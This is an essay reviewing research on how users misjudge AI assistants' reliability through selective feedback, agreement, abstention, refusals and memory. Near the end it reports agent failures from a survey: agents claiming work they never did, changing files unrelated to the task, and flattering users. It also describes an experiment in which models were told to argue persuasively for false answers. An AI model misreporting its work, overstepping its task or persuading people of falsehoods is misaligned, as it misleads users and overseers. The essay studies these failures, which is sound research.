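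When people don't learn how a case turned out, they can leave it out of their record or guess. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) argued that people guess and then treat the guess as something they observed. Their participants received feedback only after positive decisions, and came to underestimate how common positive cases were. This is what one would expect if they remembered every case they turned down as negative because they had judged it to be negative.

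*Why Don't They Learn?*, a commentary on hiring, suggests that managers probably assume they were right to reject the people they rejected, which gives them a large stock of apparently correct decisions. Later experiments supported this idea only in part. People who received feedback only after positive decisions generally made fewer positive decisions than people who saw every outcome, as the idea predicts, but not when only 10% of cases were positive.

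Filling in unseen outcomes would usually make an assistant's record look better. A user accepts an answer because she expects it to be right, hears nothing more about it, and counts it as a success. Elwin and colleagues studied how people recorded their own decisions, so applying their idea to judgments of a machine is an extrapolation. It is plausible because the user's reason for accepting the answer is also her reason for assuming it was right.

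### The visible success rate

A short calculation shows how far selective feedback can mislead someone who makes no other mistake. Let p be the assistant's true reliability, s the share of its successes that the user confirms, and e the share of its errors that she notices. Among the cases whose outcome she learns, the share of successes is

visible success rate = ps / (ps + (1 − p)e)

As an illustration, suppose the assistant gives 100 answers and 80 are right. The user confirms 60% of the right answers and notices 25% of the wrong ones.

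| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User learns the outcome | 48 | 5 | 53 |
| User does not learn it | 32 | 15 | 47 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

She sees 48 successes and 5 errors, so the visible success rate is 91%. Only 68% of the 47 answers whose outcomes she doesn't know are right. If she fills in all 47 as successes, she gets an apparent success rate of 95%. In general, this apparent rate is 1 − (1 − p)e.

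A more careful user might instead fill in the gaps with her running estimate, counting each unknown answer as 90% of a success if she currently thinks the assistant is 90% reliable. This doesn't help, because her estimate x settles where x = 0.48 + 0.47x, which again gives 91%, the same figure she would get by ignoring the unknown answers.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The visible odds equal the true odds multiplied by s/e. Here the true odds are 4 to 1 and s/e is 2.4, so the user sees 9.6 right answers for each wrong one. The visible rate is correct whenever s and e are equal, even if both are tiny. A user who learned the outcome of only one answer in fifty would still have a fair sample if successes and errors were equally likely to be included. She would need many answers for a precise estimate, but her estimate would get closer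 to the truth as she saw more. If s and e differ, seeing more answers only makes her more certain of the wrong figure. After 1,000 answers, she will have seen about 480 successes and 50 errors, and the visible rate will still be 91%.

| True reliability | Successes confirmed | Errors noticed | Visible success rate | Rate if every unknown answer counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 25% | 91% | 95% |
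| 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 88% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 84% |
| 60% | 60% | 25% | 78% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 25% | 96% | 98% |

Selective feedback can also make an assistant look worse than it is. In the third row, most errors cause obvious trouble while most successes pass without comment, so an assistant that is right 80% of the time appears to be right half the time. Counting every unknown answer as a success can never underestimate reliability, but it makes differences between assistants look smaller. If people notice a quarter of errors, assistants that are 60% and 90% reliable appear to be 90% and 97.5% reliable, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 7.5.

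Changes in e, the share of errors the user notices, can look like changes in the assistant. Suppose a new version makes as many errors as the old one, but they are subtler, so the user notices only 10% of them. The visible success rate rises from 91% to 96%, and she has good reason to think the new version is better. If her team instead starts checking more carefully and notices 60% of errors, the visible rate falls to 80%. The assistant seems to have got worse, although the visible rate now matches its true reliability.

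Nobody can calculate the true reliability, p, from the visible record alone. A visible success rate of 91% could reflect a true reliability of 91% if successes and errors are equally likely to be seen, or only 62% if successes are six times as likely to be seen as errors. To tell which, the user would need to know how many errors she has missed.

People who oversee an assistant from a distance often rely on complaints, which show them errors and almost no successes. They can't estimate the success rate from the cases they see, so they have to work from the number of complaints. Suppose an assistant mishandles 2,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 5% of the mishandled ones lead to a complaint. An overseer who receives those 100 complaints and assumes the other 9,900 conversations went well will estimate the assistant's reliability at 99%, when it is 80%.

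Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its code-review tool's findings as incorrect. This figure has the same weakness, because it leaves out wrong findings that engineers don't mark. If they mark only one in four of the wrong findings, almost 4% of all findings could be wrong, and if they mark one in twenty, almost 20% could be.

### Why errors stay hidden

The values of s and e depend on the task and on what the user knows. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why people often get little feedback on an AI's advice. People mostly ask about things they do not already know, which makes wrong answers hard for them to spot. Financial, dietary and career advice may take years to prove good or bad. A job application written with an AI's help may fail because of that help or for many other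 reasons. Some historical, personal and political questions never get a decisive answer.

A decision can also remove the evidence of whether it was right, as it did for the hiring manager. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of a college that rejects a student on a model's advice and never sees how the student would have done. An assistant that declines to answer can similarly hide an outcome.

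These reasons don't all make the assistant look more reliable. Delay can hide successes as well as errors, but a user's ignorance probably hides errors more than successes in many everyday tasks. If she asks for a spreadsheet formula and it works, she has a confirmed success, but she may never find out if it gives a plausible wrong total. She can't miss the failure if the formula produces an error message. So e is likely to be high for crude errors and low for plausible ones, and a single average will not describe every task. People who trust an assistant may also check it less, which would lower e further.

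### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

The formula assumes that any verdict the user reaches on an answer is correct. Without outside feedback, she may judge the answer by comparing it with her own opinion. Psychologists had already found that people judge human advisers partly by whether the advisers agree with them, especially on questions they feel sure about. Lu and Yin showed that people do the same with a machine.

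In their first experiment, 301 online participants each read about a person at a speed-dating event and predicted whether that person wanted to see his or her date again. They then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. They never received feedback on their own accuracy or the model's.

People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases and had mostly agreed with one another on them. The majority were right on 14 and confidently wrong on the other six. Lu and Yin made three artificial models, each right on 14 cases. One agreed with the majority on all 20, one on 14 and one on eight.

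In the last ten cases, where people tended to be unsure, all three models made the same predictions. Yet participants whose model had agreed with them most were more likely to switch to the model's answer than participants whose model had agreed with them least. The difference was about half a standard deviation. The high-agreement group also thought their model was more accurate and reliable, and they relied on it more whether it was right or wrong.

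The design shows how this habit harms users. The model that always agreed with the majority repeated all six of the majority's confident mistakes. The model that agreed least contradicted all six, although it was wrong on six cases that the majority had got right. Users relied least on this second model, even though they could have learned the most from it.

Agreement can sometimes be a useful guide to reliability. If the assistant's accuracy is p, the user's is q, and their errors are unrelated, they agree on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of yes-or-no questions. A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 60% reliable assistant on 54% of questions and with a 90% reliable one on 66%. She will rank them correctly, but the gap between them will look like 12 percentage points instead of 30. Agreement stops being useful if she is guessing, because every assistant then agrees with her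 half of the time, or if the assistant shares her mistakes, as Lu and Yin's agreeable model did.

In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 new participants learned after the first 20 cases that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them, but still received no feedback on individual cases. After that, the model's accuracy affected how much they relied on it, and its earlier agreement with them had no significant overall effect. Their opinions of the model changed less than their behaviour. Among people who had learned that their model was 80% accurate, those whose model had agreed with them more often still rated it as more competent and reliable.

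A third experiment, again without feedback, varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement reduced reliance, but only if people had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about. This evidence is weaker because Lu and Yin had to exclude about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable, and they chose whom to exclude based on how often people had agreed with the model during the experiment.

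However, *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found that a computer model's agreement with people had little effect on how much they later relied on it. The 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, and the model agreed with them on one, five or nine of ten difficult cases. Some participants learned the true outcome after each early case and others did not. Agreement affected reliance only among those who did not, and the effect was strongest when the level of agreement was moderate.

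Agreement did make people more confident in their own predictions, though again only if they had received no feedback. A user whose assistant keeps agreeing with her may therefore become more certain of her own untested opinions, which is a separate risk from trusting the assistant too much.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, and a model's agreement with a guess is weak evidence that the model is reliable. They also told participants beforehand that the model was well calibrated, and Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that information about performance weakens the effect of agreement. Agreement therefore seems most likely to influence reliance when people feel sure of their own answers and know nothing else about the model.

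### Assistants that were always wrong

Jones and colleagues studied what people learn from an assistant's record when they receive either complete feedback or none. Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. In the first three experiments, they got about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered those five again.

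The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer either every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows the share of participants who adopted the assistant's answer in that conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Last question | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
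|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Participant sure and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | Participant sure and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | Participant sure, correct half of the time | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 participants. People who got feedback relied more on the assistant that had been right, but four wrong answers in a row did not change how much people relied on an assistant when they got no feedback. Jones and colleagues ran the experiments at different times, so the two groups might also have differed in other ways.

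The third experiment removed that doubt by randomly assigning 420 participants to receive feedback or not. About half of them had conversations with the assistant. With feedback, the assistant that had always been right again persuaded more people than the one that had always been wrong, 67% to 21%. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 38% and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 48%. This suggests that people without feedback did not rely more on the better assistant, but it doesn't show that they preferred the worse one, because the ten-point difference could easily be due to chance.

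Jones and colleagues used the 67% figure to measure trust in a helpful assistant, but in the last conversation of this experiment the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Participants had started with the right answer and had been 95% confident in it on average. The assistant then persuaded 67% of those who had watched it succeed four times to abandon a correct answer. The feedback had shown them its record accurately, and that record made its one error more persuasive.

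Feedback also let participants know for certain that two of their own first four answers were confident mistakes. That may be one reason the helpful assistant persuaded 67% of people with feedback and only 38% without it. It can't explain the gap between 67% and 21%, because both of those groups learned about their own mistakes.

Other participants in the third experiment received a one-line hint from the AI instead of a conversation. Far fewer of them adopted its answer, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. So people can learn from an assistant's record without a conversation, but they seem to need to see whether its answers were right.

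The choice of the first four questions helps explain why people without feedback learned so little. The participant had answered two of them confidently and correctly, and the other two confidently and wrongly. An assistant that was always right agreed with him on the first pair and disagreed on the second, while one that was always wrong did the reverse, so each agreed with him in two of the four conversations. Someone who judged the assistants by agreement, as Lu and Yin's participants did, would have given both the same score. Jones and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

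They also discuss earlier experiments in which people did distinguish good human advisers from bad ones without feedback. In one, by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people guessed the dates of historical events. If an adviser dated the American constitution to 1450, anyone with a rough idea of the answer could tell that the advice was bad. A choice between two answers offers no such clue, and an assistant that argues fluently can make a weak answer sound reasonable.

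Participants noticed some of the assistant's errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they rated how often it had said something incorrect on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants without feedback gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, compared with 3.0 and 5.6 from those who had received feedback. Yet in the last conversation, participants without feedback relied on both assistants equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to decide that the assistant was unreliable.

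Across all four experiments, the AI abandoned its assigned answer in 8% of the conversations where that answer was false and in only one of the 1,467 where it was true. An answer the AI abandoned was therefore almost certainly false, and a user could have learned this without outside feedback. But the AI backed down too rarely for this to be much of a warning.

People's prior knowledge probably matters more. When Jones and colleagues combined their data, participants who had been 90% confident were about 17 points more likely to accept a true argument than a false one. For participants who had been 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People notice few errors on the subjects they know least about, which are also the subjects they are most likely to want help with.

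The fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers, who also argued for assigned answers, and gave every participant feedback. Participants ended up with the AI's answer in 83% of conversations and the human's in 65%. The AI was already ahead in the first conversation, before either had a record. A good record then helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half of the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI tends to start high and that people lose it when they see errors. If so, users who receive no feedback will mostly keep the trust they started with.

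These results come from an artificial setting. Participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates at one American university. The fourth used older adults recruited online, but all of them received feedback, so the finding that people cannot tell assistants apart without feedback comes only from students. Participants earned nothing for being right. The record was only four short conversations, and months of use might give people clues that they could not pick up in one session.

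The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the fourth used GPT-5. Both were told to be as persuasive as possible, even when their assigned answer was false. An ordinary assistant makes most of its errors by accident and may argue for them less skilfully, which could make them easier to notice.

Most users receive some feedback, but Jones and colleagues tested only complete feedback and none at all. With partial feedback, users could still identify the study's most extreme assistants, because even someone who noticed few errors would see only errors from an assistant that was always wrong and only successes from one that was always right. Selective feedback distorts the record of an assistant between those extremes. If a user confirmed 60% of successes and noticed 25% of errors, an assistant that was right half the time would appear right 71% of the time.

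## How misses and refusals are judged

A user can check a wrong answer, but when an assistant stays silent or declines to answer, she has nothing to check. A miss then looks exactly like a correct refusal, and she can tell them apart only with information the assistant did not give her.

### What it takes to score a silence

An engineer learns that a review tool missed a defect when somebody else finds it, such as a second reviewer or a customer whose program crashes. When the tool is right to flag nothing, no defect turns up, and she has no reason to think about it. She also can't be sure the tool was right, because the code may contain a defect that nobody has found yet.

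Assistant Two, for example, was silent on 80 changes, of which 4 were defective. If two of those defects are later discovered, its team sees two misses and 78 silences after which nothing happened. Someone who counts only noticeable events would count two failures and no successes, when the silences actually included 76 successes and 4 failures. Dividing the known misses by the number of silences would give a much better estimate, but few people keep count of silences.

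Refusals to answer are even harder to judge, because there are two ways to define a correct one. A refusal can be correct because the available evidence doesn't settle the question, or because the answer the assistant held back would have been wrong. If the evidence settles the question but the assistant would have misread it, the refusal is a miss by the first definition but correct by the second.

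The second definition depends on what the assistant would have said if it had answered. Suppose it receives 100 questions, answers 80 of them, gets 76 right and declines the other 20. If 16 of the 20 withheld answers would have been wrong, declining saved the user from 16 errors and deprived her of 4 right answers. If only one would have been wrong, declining saved her from one error and deprived her of 19 right answers. In both cases, she gets the same 80 answers, 95% of them right, and the same 20 refusals.

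Looking up the answer helps a user only a little in judging a refusal, because a search can discredit a refusal more easily than it can vindicate one. If she finds the answer in a minute, the refusal looks like a failure, although the assistant might have got the answer wrong. If she doesn't find it, the question may be unanswerable, or she may not have looked hard enough.

### Why absences are hard to learn from

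Complete feedback would not remove all of the difficulty. Animals learn more easily when the presence of a feature signals something than when its absence does, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. In an experiment with eight pigeons described in *Production and perception rules underlying visual patterns*, researchers rewarded some birds for pecking at images that contained a flaw in colour, and others for pecking at images that did not. All eight learned the task, but the birds rewarded for pecking at flawed images learned it significantly faster, even though both groups had to make the same distinction.

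*Mechanisms of object recognition* explains the effect with error-driven learning, the principle behind the Rescorla–Wagner model. A bird must learn to peck before it can learn when not to, because it learns to hold back only when an expected reward fails to arrive. If the rewarded images share a distinctive feature, each reward strengthens the response to that feature. If the images are alike only in lacking such a feature, the bird has to learn about each background separately, which takes longer.

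Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported the same effect in adult humans in 1980. It fits the low weight that people give to joint absence in contingency experiments, and it suggests that a team will learn what a tool's flags mean sooner than what the absence of a flag means. Unlike a pigeon, an engineer can be told what the absence of a flag is supposed to mean, but she still has to learn from experience how often the tool is correct when it flags nothing.

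### False alarms and misses

Studies of automated warnings usually distinguish compliance, which means acting when the system gives an alarm, from reliance, which means taking no action when it is silent. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one.

The type of error a detector makes affects how much people rely on its alarms and its silences. Sanchez and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding reliance on automation*, had younger and older adults drive a simulated combine harvester with an imperfect obstacle detector. People whose detector mostly gave false alarms relied too little on its alarms and too much on its silences. People whose detector mostly missed obstacles did the reverse. Older adults adjusted in the same way but took longer.

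This is broadly sensible, because a detector that often misses obstacles but rarely gives a false alarm deserves attention when it sounds and little confidence when it is silent. In an earlier experiment, Dixon and colleagues (2007) found a less symmetrical pattern, in which false alarms damaged people's responses to both alarms and silence, while misses affected only their responses to silence. Both patterns can be true, since false alarms may make people somewhat less willing to trust a system's silence than they would be with a perfect system, yet still more willing than with one that often misses things.

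The evidence on trust is more mixed. Researchers have often reported that false alarms lower trust more than misses do, but false alarms are usually also easier to notice. A false alarm makes people look and find nothing, while a miss may go unnoticed. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two kinds of error equally noticeable in a simulated drone-monitoring task with 68 participants, using a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. Both kinds of error then lowered trust by similar amounts. But as Sanchez and colleagues had also found, people followed alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses and accepted its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms.

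So people may simply be less aware of misses, rather than more forgiving of them. That would be a problem for teams using review tools, which show false alarms as comments on the screen but give no sign of misses. However, an experiment with 68 people could easily fail to detect a modest difference in trust.

A weather experiment slightly supports the same explanation. In Short (2026), *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, students advised a school on whether to close, which it should do if at least six inches of snow fell. After every decision, they learned how much snow had fallen and whether the forecast had pointed to the right choice. The "error type" in the title is the cause of an error (unpredictable weather or a faulty calculation), but the forecasts included both false alarms and misses.

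In the first experiment, students in the 90% reliability group judged two forecasters that each made one serious error in ten forecasts. One predicted six inches when four fell, a false alarm, and the other predicted four when six fell, a miss. The students trusted the two about equally. A miss was as easy to see as a false alarm because the forecaster always gave a number and the students always learned the outcome. The comparison is weak, though, because the forecaster that made the miss also displayed the data behind its predictions, which could have hidden a difference in trust.

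Even when people can check every case, they need many cases to notice that a system has become less reliable. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. After training, they checked 100 of the aid's verdicts and pressed a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable. Its reliability started at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell unannounced by 5 or 10 percentage points.

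After 100 cases, an aid that began at 90% had to lose an estimated 4.6 points before people had an even chance of having reported a failure. For an aid that began at 75%, the estimate was only 2.5 points. People were more likely to suspect the worse aid even when nothing had changed, so the lower figure doesn't mean they were better at monitoring it. According to the fitted model, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a failure in an unchanged 75% aid, compared with 9% for an unchanged 90% aid.

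The aid made only false alarms in half of the scenarios and only misses in the other half. This analysis combined the two halves, so it doesn't show which kind of error people noticed sooner. It does suggest that a rise in misses would be hard to notice in ordinary use. A loss of 4.6 points means about five extra errors in 100 cases. If those errors were misses and only a quarter of them came to light, the user would learn of about one.

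### When an assistant withholds its advice

An assistant that abstains gives no verdict, unlike a review tool whose silence normally means it checked and found nothing. Designers use abstention to keep doubtful advice from people who might follow it, and this can work in simple tasks. In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), 108 people labeled sentences with help from a computer system. They chose the correct label less often when the system gave wrong suggestions than when it abstained.

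Developers often use simulations to estimate the benefit of abstention, assuming that people who receive no advice from the AI will decide as they would without one. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. Each read the records of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and decided which of three conditions to treat, if any: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Patients could have any combination of the three, or none.

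Clinicians handled the first three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. For the other group, the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. In place of the hidden predictions, clinicians saw a message saying that the model deferred to them. About 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong, so most of these abstentions were correct when judged by the withheld answers. The procedure gave clinicians no feedback on the true diagnoses.

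The table covers the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or the system would have withheld it.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who lacked the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients who had it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Overall accuracy recovered only 5 of the 12 points lost. The remaining gap compared with working without AI was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was. In this illness, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily.

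Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the AI's abstention to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Before seeing the AI's predictions, clinicians in this group had to tick a box confirming that the model might or might not have classified the condition as present, so a clear instruction was apparently not enough to prevent this misreading. Another possibility is that the predictions still on the screen drew clinicians' attention to the other conditions. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians.

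Abstention can also change how people respond to the advice they do receive. In an experiment by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, usually saw advice from an AI, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether their choices or the advice were right.

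For one group, the AI advised on every decision. The other group read that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but it actually withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions and displayed "No advice available." On the last two decisions, the AI gave everyone sound advice that differed from their own choice, and the researchers recorded how often people switched.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
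|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financial experts | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The "experts" were the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall among the other participants was not. People's accuracy on the tasks did not predict how abstention affected them, so the effect seems to have depended on whether they thought of themselves as experts.

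Among experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance of the AI's advice was similar in both conditions before the first abstention. It then fell from 57% to 41% when the AI always advised, but changed little when the AI sometimes abstained. Abstention therefore seems to have kept experts from tiring of the advice and increasingly ignoring it.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to reduced mental effort. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained did report less effort, but this accounted for only an estimated 2.3 or so of the 15 percentage points between the groups. The AI that always advised also contradicted people more often, because on two decisions it recommended a different option even when their own choice was good. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements explained the result, but 115 experts split between two conditions are too few to rule this out.

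All the advice this AI withheld would have been sound, so each abstention was a mistake if judged by the withheld answer, though participants could not have known this. Experts became more willing to accept the AI's advice but not significantly more confident in its recommendations, so their greater willingness is poor evidence that they credited the AI for abstaining.

### Two kinds of refusal

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes refusals of questions beyond a model's knowledge from refusals of requests that break a rule, such as requests for private information or harmful instructions. The two can be worded almost identically, but judging the first kind requires knowing whether the answer would have been right, while judging the second requires knowing how much harm it would have done, which may be greatest when the answer is accurate.

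The boundary between answering and refusing is also vague. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, counts expressions of uncertainty and conflicting conclusions as abstention. It also notes that a model can say it can't answer and then offer a guess. A user who remembers the guess may not count the response as a refusal.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of users' opinions of refusals based on knowledge. The researchers showed 599 Americans 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with a response written in advance by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some responses were correct, some were deliberately false, and some were refusals. Participants rated every response before the researchers debriefed them.

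People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false answers, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. When two of the 18 responses were unexplained refusals, people rated their satisfaction with those refusals at an average of 1.23 out of 5. Adding a brief reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.91. With four refusals, the reasons made no significant difference.

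People disliked the refusals, but their overall ratings of the system, which covered qualities such as competence, reliability and usefulness, were about the same whether it never refused, refused twice or refused four times. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred the system that never refused. Nahar and colleagues note that in an earlier study, people also found a system that sometimes abstained as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a prediction.

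The refusals also did not lead people to rate the system's remaining answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users did not take refusal as a sign of selectivity, but the system was not selective. It gave nine correct and nine false answers without refusals, eight of each with two refusals, and seven of each with four. Because half of its answers were false in every condition, participants who gave it no extra credit for refusing were right. The study therefore does not show whether they would have noticed well-chosen refusals.

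People who use an assistant for work may value such refusals more. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI tool for policy and development research, participants generally preferred "I don't know" to speculation when the stakes were high, though one warned that he would go to Google if the tool gave that answer too often. The participants were commenting on a specialised tool and did not rate refusals that the researchers had checked.

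Users respond less favourably to safety refusals. Nahar and colleagues summarise earlier work in which users found short, unexplained denials frustrating and rated ethical refusals well below ordinary answers. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several ways of responding to risky requests and varied the user's intent in each scenario. Participants preferred full compliance to any refusal, and an explained refusal to a blunt one. The form of the response affected their judgments far more than the user's intent did. If participants were giving credit for correct refusals, intent should have mattered a good deal, because a refusal is much easier to justify when the user means harm.

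### Credit for correct refusals

None of these studies directly measured how much credit people give an assistant for a refusal they know was correct. Nahar and colleagues asked people how accurate each answer was but did not ask the same about refusals. All of their questions had known answers, so no refusal was justified by insufficient evidence. Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' decisions rather than their opinion of the AI, and participants in the finance experiment could not tell a good abstention from a bad one.

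A direct test would show participants, after each refusal, what the assistant would have answered and whether that answer was right. Participants would then estimate the share of all cases it had handled correctly. If they still undervalued correct refusals, the problem would be how they weighted outcomes. If their estimates were accurate, the problem in ordinary use would be that they never see the withheld answers. An auditor could obtain those answers by having the assistant respond to a sample of the questions it had declined.

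## What people recall when asked how reliable an assistant has been

A manager deciding whether to renew a review tool might ask the engineer how reliable it has been. The engineer has no tally, so she answers from what she remembers of the past few months. She learned the outcomes of only some reviews, and she has since forgotten many of those. If she forgets errors faster than successes, or the reverse, her answer will be skewed even if she saw a fair sample of both.

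### Judging frequency by ease of recall

People often estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. On some lists, 19 of the names belonged to famous women and 20 to less famous men, and on others the sexes were reversed. People who tried to write down the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. A separate group of 99 people judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Everyone had heard the whole list moments earlier, so selective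 feedback can't explain the mistake.

Some categories are also easier to search for in memory. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K as the third letter. Similarly, an engineer can probably search her memory more easily for bugs the tool caught than for changes it correctly didn't flag.

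Tversky and Kahneman noted that people may judge frequency from a general impression when there are many similar events or a lot of time has passed, because recalling examples is then difficult. In experiments, people who watched long series of simple events, such as coloured lights, were usually quite accurate about how often each one had occurred. Someone who has asked an assistant a thousand short, similar questions may therefore have a reasonable sense of its success rate without remembering any particular answer.

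### Expected successes and surprising errors

The availability heuristic does not by itself predict whether successes or errors will be easier to recall. There are reasons to expect either.

People may remember an assistant's successes more easily than its failures if they expect it to succeed. Tversky and Kahneman played people a recording of word pairs in which a related pair, such as "knife–fork", came up as often as an unrelated pair, such as "head–fork". People remembered the related pairs better and thought they had heard them more often. A user who already associates an assistant with being right might overestimate how often it succeeds for the same reason. Most successes are routine and hard to tell apart, though, so they may add more to her general impression than to the examples she can name.

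The opposite prediction is that people will remember errors, because they expect machines to be almost perfect and an error violates that expectation. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found a pattern that fits this prediction. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid reliable at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

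An explanation may have made the errors less surprising. But an error can reduce trust whether or not people remember it later, so these results are only indirect evidence about memory. Some errors also surprise people more than others. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate when its errors were on easy tasks.

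Estimates made right after each case aren't conclusive either. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people bet on a robot less confidently just after they saw it drop something, but more confidently than at the start once they had seen it succeed.

The size of the possible distortion is easier to calculate than its direction. Suppose a user of the assistant that gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones remembers 65% of one kind of outcome and 42% of the other, the rates at which people remembered the famous and less famous names. The table shows the share of successes among the outcomes she remembers. Its second row uses the earlier selective-feedback example, in which she learned of 48 successes and 5 errors.

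| Outcomes the user learned | If successes are more memorable | If errors are more memorable |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 86% | 72% |
| 48 successes and 5 errors | 94% | 86% |

If a user learned every outcome but remembered errors better than successes, she would underestimate the assistant's reliability. If she noticed only a quarter of its errors, remembering them better would partly make up for the ones she missed and bring her estimate closer to the true 80%. Errors would have to be 2.4 times as memorable as successes to correct her estimate completely.

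### Failures that users did not think of

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about what users of AI remember. The researchers studied "delegation failures", in which an AI agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect or want. For example, an agent might report work it never did, or change files unrelated to the task. Using Reddit posts, the researchers sorted these failures into 23 types. They left out cases in which an agent was simply unable to solve a problem, so the 23 types cover only part of what makes an assistant unreliable.

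They then surveyed 73 people who often delegated work to agents. Each participant first described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Later, participants read descriptions and examples of five types of failure and said whether they had experienced each one. The researchers gave no feedback on the agents' work, so participants could report only failures they had noticed themselves.

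Only 36 of the 73 participants initially described a specific delegation failure, while the others gave vaguer or more general answers. Together, the answers covered 14 of the 23 failure types. But for every type, at least one participant reported having experienced it after reading its description. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

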